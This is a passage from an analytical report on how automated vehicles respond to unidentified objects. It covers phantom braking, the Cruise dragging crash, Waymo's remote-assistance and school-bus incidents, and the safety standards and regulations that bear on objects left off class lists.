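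Honda's emergency braking has a worse record. NHTSA received 1,294 complaints that it had activated for no reason in CR-Vs and Accords, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Carrier Management (2024) gives a wider count of 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related, for the roughly 3 million cars under investigation. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers another 295,000 Hondas, with 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries. In July 2026, Honda offered new software for some of the Accords and CR-Vs because programming faults could cause "unexpected vehicle deceleration" (*Product Update*, 2026).

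Complaints are a poor basis for estimating crash rates, because people who crash are more likely to complain. Even so, the contrast fits the assumption that moderate slowing does much less harm than an emergency stop. However, the Tesla drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, and a driverless car has nobody to do that.

Cruise's automated cars also braked unexpectedly. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. In all three, the software was driving with a human safety driver at the wheel. Cruise's August 2024 recall report lists eight collisions that may be related and gives three possible causes: the software mispredicted what the road user behind would do, the sensors were less precise at such short range, or the software reacted wrongly to something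 ahead. Cruise disputed the agency's conclusion, saying its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers.

Carmakers use the same risk to argue against strict braking standards. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reports that an industry alliance expects the US rule on automatic emergency braking to cause additional rear-end collisions. The rule requires cars to avoid touching the test target, and the industry asked NHTSA to allow low-speed contact. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) rejects the request and cites a car with a below-average price that already met the requirements. Neither side could measure how often cars built to the rule would brake falsely in traffic, because they were not yet on the road in large numbers.

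### Defaults that need no class

The software should keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, which Uber's software in Tempe did not do. This takes almost no extra computation. The main danger is joining two objects into one track. A child who runs out from behind a parked van could be assigned the van's earlier positions and briefly appear stationary. The software should therefore start a new track if the object's position or size jumps.

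The software should also keep a record of any object that disappears from view, including the area around its last position where it might now be. A pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s could be 2.6 metres away in any direction after two seconds. If the planner deletes the record, it treats that whole area as empty.

Once the software has recorded an object's position over time, it can predict the object's path from its motion. But the measured speed is unreliable at first. If each position may be wrong by 10 centimetres, the speed calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart can be wrong by 2 m/s, which is faster than most people walk. With positions half a second apart, the possible error falls to 0.4 m/s, but a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres in that time.

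The prediction for a stationary object also needs to include some chance that it will start to move. If the planner braked hard for that chance, the car would stop for every bin on the pavement, but the planner can slow the car slightly or move it over.

Another default is to assume the most vulnerable class that the evidence allows. If a shape could be a child or a bin, the planner treats it as a child when deciding how much risk to accept. The object's size, height and speed rule out some classes. For example, an object six metres long cannot be a child. The planner should use this assumption only to estimate the harm of a collision. If it also used the "pedestrian" class to predict motion, it would predict that a loose tyre bouncing along a freeway would move at walking pace.

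Treating every unidentified object as a possible person causes problems when the detector reports many objects that aren't there, such as patches of exhaust. This default therefore works best when combined with other evidence that the object is solid, such as repeated lidar returns from the same place.

Leaving more room is less disruptive than slowing down, but there is seldom much room to give. The lane next to the Uber car's was 13.6 feet (4.1 metres) wide, so a car two metres wide in the centre of it could move about one metre to either side without leaving the lane. That helps with a suitcase on the lane marking but not with one in the middle of the lane. Moving over may also bring the car closer to a cyclist on the other side, and then slowing down is safer.

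### The Cruise dragging crash

On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed a street against the signal and stopped in the lane to the left of a driverless Cruise car. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and published a redacted version of its analysis (Cruise, 2024). The table combines this analysis with the timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which was assembled from the same material.

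| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan could collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
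| −0.25 | The software detects occupied space and starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over |
| 5.8 | The software detects abnormal wheel movement and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for the last time |

Cruise's software already treated every unclassified object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle, so it braked for the occupied space even after its "pedestrian" label became unstable. For this reason, Exponent concluded that the unstable label did not affect what the car did after the collision.

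The car braked too late to avoid hitting her. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, but she landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to detect her. The car could have reacted earlier, when its cameras had a full view of the Nissan hitting her. The published speeds suggest that this would have been early enough, though Exponent doubts it. The Cruise car was then about 23 metres from where it later hit her and moving at 17.6 mph. Braking at only 2 m/s² would have stopped it in about 16 metres.

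The software did not react because it compared each predicted path only with the car's own. It predicted that neither the pedestrian nor the Nissan would enter the car's lane, and did not check whether they might hit each other. Koopman also criticises the car's acceleration from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. The software correctly predicted that she would get clear, but the extra speed left less time to respond when something unexpected happened.

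### When stopping is not the end

As a last resort, an automated vehicle that can't continue its trip safely tries to reach a stable, stopped state, which developers usually call a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the name overstates the requirement, because the standard definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. The vehicle can stop in its lane or pull over, but pulling over requires it to keep driving while something is wrong.

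Cruise's software decided whether to stop or pull over partly by where the car had been hit. The car was meant to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, and to move to the outermost lane after a less severe side collision. The pedestrian lay so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and chose to pull over.

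The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. It drove at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The manoeuvre ended because the resistance of her body made the wheels turn at different speeds. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

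Staying put after such a collision has a much lower expected harm than moving. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person is under the car, that dragging them is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, and that blocking the lane for a minute is about as bad as one needless stop. The expected harm of moving is then equal to 10 needless stops, and that of waiting is equal to about one. Cruise's software assumed it had just hit a vulnerable road user, so a sensible estimate of the chance would have been far higher than 1%.

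Koopman recommends that after a crash, a car wait briefly for a human to check before it moves again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that this could have avoided the dragging entirely. The Cruise car waited about a twentieth of a second. In its 2023 recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar failure, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its new software would have kept the car stationary.

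A Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica behaved more as Koopman recommends. According to the NTSB, it braked and stopped in its lane almost at once. A remote worker called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. This case was easier than the one in San Francisco because the child, who had minor injuries, had already walked to the pavement.

### Asking a human

In remote assistance, a human elsewhere answers the vehicle's queries or suggests a path. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes Waymo's "fleet response" agents, who answer queries from the software while it keeps control of the car. Remote help is too slow for braking decisions. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the collision, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian. A remote human can, however,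 help decide whether a stopped car should move again.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how both software and people can get that decision wrong. In the failures behind its December 2025 recall, 25E-084, the cars recognised the buses. According to Waymo's filing, the cars had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and in August 2025 the company released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the software determined that they were in its way. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and by 17 November it had updated all 3,067 cars so that staying still for the bus took priority. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school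 buses in new incidents* (2026).

Another car passed a school bus after the update, this time after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. Several human drivers went past. The Waymo sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the agent replied "No". The car then passed the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo passed another school bus in Austin on 25 March.

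The published findings do not explain why the agent answered as they did. But a planner can limit the damage from a wrong answer by weighing it against the evidence it already has. Suppose the software is 95% sure that a bus's signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. The odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of active signals. A "No" from the agent multiplies them by 0.01/0.99, which leaves a 16% chance that the signals are active. That is far too high to drive past a bus where children may be crossing, especially as waiting takes only a minute or so.

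A second "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.2% only if the two agents made independent mistakes. Two people looking at the same blurred video may well make the same mistake, so a clearer picture or a few more seconds of video could help more than another opinion.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Human help also slows down when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a human to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

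A traffic light is a known object, and the software had a suitable rule for dark ones. The delays came from the extra check, which Waymo says it introduced "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. Waymo then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively.

A queue can form quickly. In a hypothetical fleet, 1,000 cars each send one question an hour to 12 agents, who need 30 seconds per answer. The agents can answer 1,440 questions an hour, so they keep up. If a power cut raises the rate to four questions an hour from each moving car, about 310 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and a new question will take some 13 minutes to reach an agent. Any fleet that sizes its staff for ordinary days has this problem. Many cars can also meet unusual objects at once, as when a storm covers a district's roads with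 branches.

SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports from a later hearing that at least three stopped Waymos hindered emergency services during the power cut. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge of requests also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews call to have a car moved.

Robotaxis were also blocking one another. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. During the power cut, Waymo eventually suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves.

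### Should an unknown object stop the car?

The argument for stopping by default is that a needless stop usually delays the car by a few seconds, while hitting a person can't be undone. Stopping for anything unidentified also protects against hitting objects nobody thought to put on a class list, and it doesn't require the software to estimate tiny probabilities. Once the car has stopped, a human can look at the scene, and the car can collect more evidence without further risk to whatever is in front of it.

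The main argument against stopping for every flagged object is that the car would spend much of its day standing in traffic, because there are hundreds of false alarms for each unlisted object found. Too many stops may also lead developers to weaken the rule. Uber's engineers were worried enough about false alarms to suppress emergency braking for one second. Koopman suspects a similar pressure at Cruise, where public anger over stranded robotaxis may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane too quickly.

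A stopped car also endangers others, particularly on a freeway. According to research that Exponent cites, drivers take about two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. At 65 mph, a driver would cover 58 to 87 metres before braking and another 60 or so while stopping. A driver who first noticed the stopped car from 100 metres away would hit it unless they could steer round it.

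A stop can last much longer than a few seconds. After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) links the state's new rules to similar incidents.

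Much of the disagreement disappears if the rule depends on where the object is and how good the evidence is. If something solid blocks the lane and the car can't pass it safely, the car has to stop, whatever the object is. If the object is beside the lane, or the only evidence is an uncertain detection, slowing down and leaving room protects against most of the harm, with far fewer drawbacks than stopping. On a freeway, changing lanes early is usually better than stopping if the next lane is clear.

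A car that may have just hit something should by default stay still until a human or sensors that can cover the space right next to and underneath it have shown that nobody is there. Its sensors are least reliable in that space, and it has already stopped or nearly stopped, so it has little to gain from moving. The exception is a car in immediate danger where it stands, such as on a railway crossing. A developer has to decide in advance how the software will weigh the risk of moving against the risk of staying.

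## What do safety standards and regulators require for unlisted objects?

Regulators leave most of these design decisions to the developer. Rules for automatic emergency braking (AEB) list the targets that a car must brake for in tests, which do not include mattresses. Rules for automated driving set a general duty to respond to obstacles, including debris, but regulators rely largely on the manufacturer's own argument that its vehicle meets that duty.

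### Hazards nobody has found yet

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, deals with faults, but nothing in a Tesla's emergency braking had broken when the car drove under a crossing trailer in Williston. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise without a fault because a system's specification or performance is inadequate. For example, a class list without animals is a gap in the specification, while missing a pedestrian in heavy rain is a gap in the detector's performance.

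The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples here are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car brakes for a crate, and the developer has tested it | Area 2: the developer knows that the car overlooks thin chains |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car would steer round a fallen piano, but nobody has tried | Area 3: the car would hit a kind of gate that nobody has thought of |

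A scenario includes the conditions as well as the object, so a mattress can be in Area 1 at noon and in Area 3 at dusk.

Developers look for triggering conditions, the details of a scenario that set off a hazardous reaction, such as low sun behind a pale trailer. They can then change the system, restrict where it operates or hand control to a human. Area 3 is harder, because a developer can't write a test for a scenario it hasn't imagined. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the goal as proving that the likelihood of meeting further unknown and unsafe scenarios is "sufficiently low". A developer therefore has to estimate how often objects missing from its list will cause harm, without having to name them all, and decide beforehand how much of that risk is acceptable.

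Developers may leave some components out of this analysis. Under ISO 26262, engineers can rate a component "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that developers often take this rating as proof that the component is free of SOTIF hazards. An AI perception component can have a QM rating and still make perception errors. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for machine learning, including on specifying and checking training data, which is directly relevant to class lists.

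Under UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. An assessor then judges the argument. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* stresses that UL 4600 is not a test and prescribes no technology. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), contains long lists of topics, called prompts, that the safety case should address. UL says these lists are not exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever matters in their own operational design domain (ODD).

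A developer therefore can't defend its class list by showing that the list covers every object in the prompts. If the vehicle will drive past farms, the safety case should deal with loose livestock whether or not a prompt mentions it. How well this works depends on whether the assessor notices what the developer left out. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

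### Emergency braking and its named targets

The US rule on emergency braking, FMVSS 127, is much more specific. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its main requirements for new cars and light trucks:

- The car must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph.
- It must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph.
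- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.

Under the rule NHTSA issued in 2024, the vehicle ahead has to be in the same lane and facing the same way. A trailer crossing the road, like those in Williston and Delray Beach, doesn't meet that definition, and neither does a crash attenuator. The NTSB had asked for tests with both years earlier. UN Regulation 152, the equivalent rule in Europe and many other countries, tests cars, pedestrians and, in its later versions, bicycles. Both rules allow a car to brake for other things, but it can pass without doing so.

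Even these targets are disputed. The industry's main US association challenged FMVSS 127 in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The change is not yet final, despite the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, objects that the delay is unnecessary and finds it odd that the same government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

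Driver assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision "are not designed to handle each and every situation", according to the UN regulation on them, published by EUR-Lex. The regulation leaves the driver in control, which is reasonable only if drivers know which situations the systems cannot handle.

### Open duties for automated driving

The rules for automated driving are broader because a driverless car has no driver to respond to objects the system misses. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to "detect and respond appropriately to objects and events" that matter for driving within its ODD. Its explicitly non-exhaustive list of examples includes wheelchair users, road works and "obstacles (e.g. debris, lost cargo)". In an emergency, the vehicle must also detect the risk of hitting "a suddenly appearing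 obstacle (debris, lost load)" and brake or steer to avoid it.

The regulation's definition of the driving task mentions classifying objects, but the vehicle's duty is to detect and respond to them. A vehicle would therefore comply if it stopped for a solid object it can't identify, and correctly labeling a mattress would not excuse driving into it.

The emergency duty covers only "reasonably foreseeable" collisions. Because the regulation mentions lost loads, a manufacturer could hardly call a fallen mattress unforeseeable, but it might argue that an escaped ostrich was. The manufacturer also sets the criteria for how much risk may remain, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparing overall risk with that of manually driven vehicles. An average like this, or like Waymo's injury rate, could hide poor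 handling of rare objects.

After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, and it can't resume normal operation until self-checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that it is in a safe state. But Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco while trying to reach a minimal risk condition, and the rule's wording doesn't require the self-checks to cover the space under the car.

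*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026), an amendment, removes the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for vehicles with automated valet parking and adds requirements for that use. The parking system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, but several of the tests are narrower than this duty. In these tests, the authority places a "smallest relevant object" around the car or in its path, for example behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to".

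Read literally, the definition is circular. A system that overlooks a crawling toddler could pass a test that uses a dummy of a standing child, because the toddler is smaller than anything the system can detect. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios, so it could reject that dummy, but the text does not require it to.

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved general rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is mainly for countries that approve vehicles before sale. According to the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, so it can't take effect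 before late January 2027. The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for members of a treaty that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start bringing such a regulation into its own law, but can give notice that it can't. China's delegate said in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

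Both UN texts rely more on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in use than on pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft sets no single performance figure. This approach suits unlisted objects in principle, since a safety case can cover hazards that no test includes. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in autumn 2026 that Regulation 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements. The experts also discussed networks that turn sensor data directly into steering, including how they handle unknown scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs reports their common view that the regulation generally applies to such systems too.

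Regulators also have to decide which objects to list in their own definitions. In May 2026, the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reports that some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. A separate proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add animals and children, including those under the vehicle, to the examples of "safety-relevant objects". A limit based on size, or on the harm a collision would cause, would exclude insects without requiring a list of species.

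### Before and after a crash in the United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority checks an automated driving system before it goes on the road. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated driving on public roads and evaluate whether each plan contained appropriate safeguards. It urged Arizona to require an application with a plan to manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

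NHTSA (2020) declined to make self-assessments mandatory. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to improve transparency and safety. The lack of agreed measures made the reports hard to score, but it was a weaker reason not to collect them. Even from an unscored report, NHTSA could have learned that Uber's software treated unidentified objects as stationary, provided that the form included a question about this. NHTSA's voluntary template does include a section on detecting and responding to objects.

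The agency promised to reconsider once there was more consensus. In July 2026, it opened a consultation on updating its guidance, which remains voluntary. The proposed chapters include safety cases, work zones and remote assistance. Comments are due by July 2027.

The main federal tool is therefore the recall. When a manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must report it, notify owners and fix it for free. A collision with any object can prompt an investigation, so regulators don't need to list objects in advance. But something has to go wrong first, usually more than once, as with Waymo's 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar objects. A recall also tends to fix the response to only one kind of object, so a fleet that now stops for chains may still hit a fallen ladder. NHTSA may also find no defect, as happened after the Williston crash.

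### Can a test include objects nobody has named?

A carmaker gains nothing under FMVSS 127 by braking for an unlisted object such as a sofa, and trying to do so adds some risk of false alarms. Critics of fixed test targets expect manufacturers to design systems around those targets. In track tests after the Williston crash, cars handled rear-end collisions but not crossing targets, which is consistent with that concern. The results don't prove that tests caused the gap, because rear-end crashes are common and crossing traffic was harder to detect at the time.

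One reason to name targets is that US law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, so that two laboratories testing the same car reach the same result. A laboratory can't fail a car under a requirement to "respond appropriately to obstacles" until somebody chooses the obstacle, its size, the speed and the light. Standards with named targets can also prevent a great deal of harm. NHTSA estimated that FMVSS 127 would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, all in collisions with vehicles and pedestrians.

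A test can be repeated as long as the laboratory records exactly which object it used, so the carmaker doesn't need to know the object beforehand. An authority could keep several hundred objects of known size, shape and material, and draw 30 of them at random for each new system. If a car failed on a rolled carpet, another laboratory could repeat the test with the same carpet.

This would fit European approval better than the US system, where manufacturers must be able to certify compliance themselves before any government test. A US rule could instead publish a range, such as any solid object between 30 centimetres and two metres high, much as FMVSS 127 covers a range of speeds. Manufacturers would know the rule but couldn't train for a particular shape. Either version would work best alongside the named targets, because a random draw might otherwise leave out the pedestrian target.

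### How many miles without an event?

ISO 21448 asks for evidence that unknown hazards are rare, and one source of evidence is driving a long way without meeting one. If harmful events happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is

$$P(\text{no events}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The probability of driving $n$ miles without an event falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3, where $\lambda$ is the event rate per mile. After $n$ miles without an event, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Each event that occurs raises the number of miles needed to support the same bound.

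| Rate to rule out | Miles needed with no events | With one event | With two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million miles | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 per 10 million miles | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million |
| 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million | 474 million | 630 million |

A developer would need 300 million miles without a recurrence to show that new software had reduced the rate of failures like Cruise's in San Francisco to below one per 100 million miles, the lower end of Cruise's own estimate. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would take 500 days to cover that distance. The calculation assumes that the software and the roads don't change during that time, but Waymo updated its software for closed lanes alone at least twice in 2026. Miles driven with older versions, or in a city without snow, are weaker evidence about the current version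 in a new place.

Developers can get results sooner by counting warning signs that are more common than crashes. The European Commission tested two such measures, the distance to the object ahead and the time until a collision with it, on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the measures separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.88 and 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Both measures require the car to detect the object. If it doesn't detect a chain across a driveway, it won't record a near miss, so someone has to check the recordings for unlisted objects with other software or by eye.

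Staged tests are faster still. If a car handles 300 different objects without a failure, the same rule puts its failure rate below 1% per object, with 95% confidence. Suppose fleet records show that a car meets an unlisted object in its path once every 10,000 miles. A failure rate below 1% then means less than one failure per million miles. Showing that by driving alone would take three million miles. Showing a rate below one failure per 100 million miles would take staged tests with 30,000 different objects, which is realistic only in simulation.

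The 300 objects must also resemble what cars meet on the road, in roughly the same proportions. Recordings from robotaxi fleets are probably the best source, but they belong to the companies whose cars the authority would be testing, and they may leave out objects that the cars never detected.
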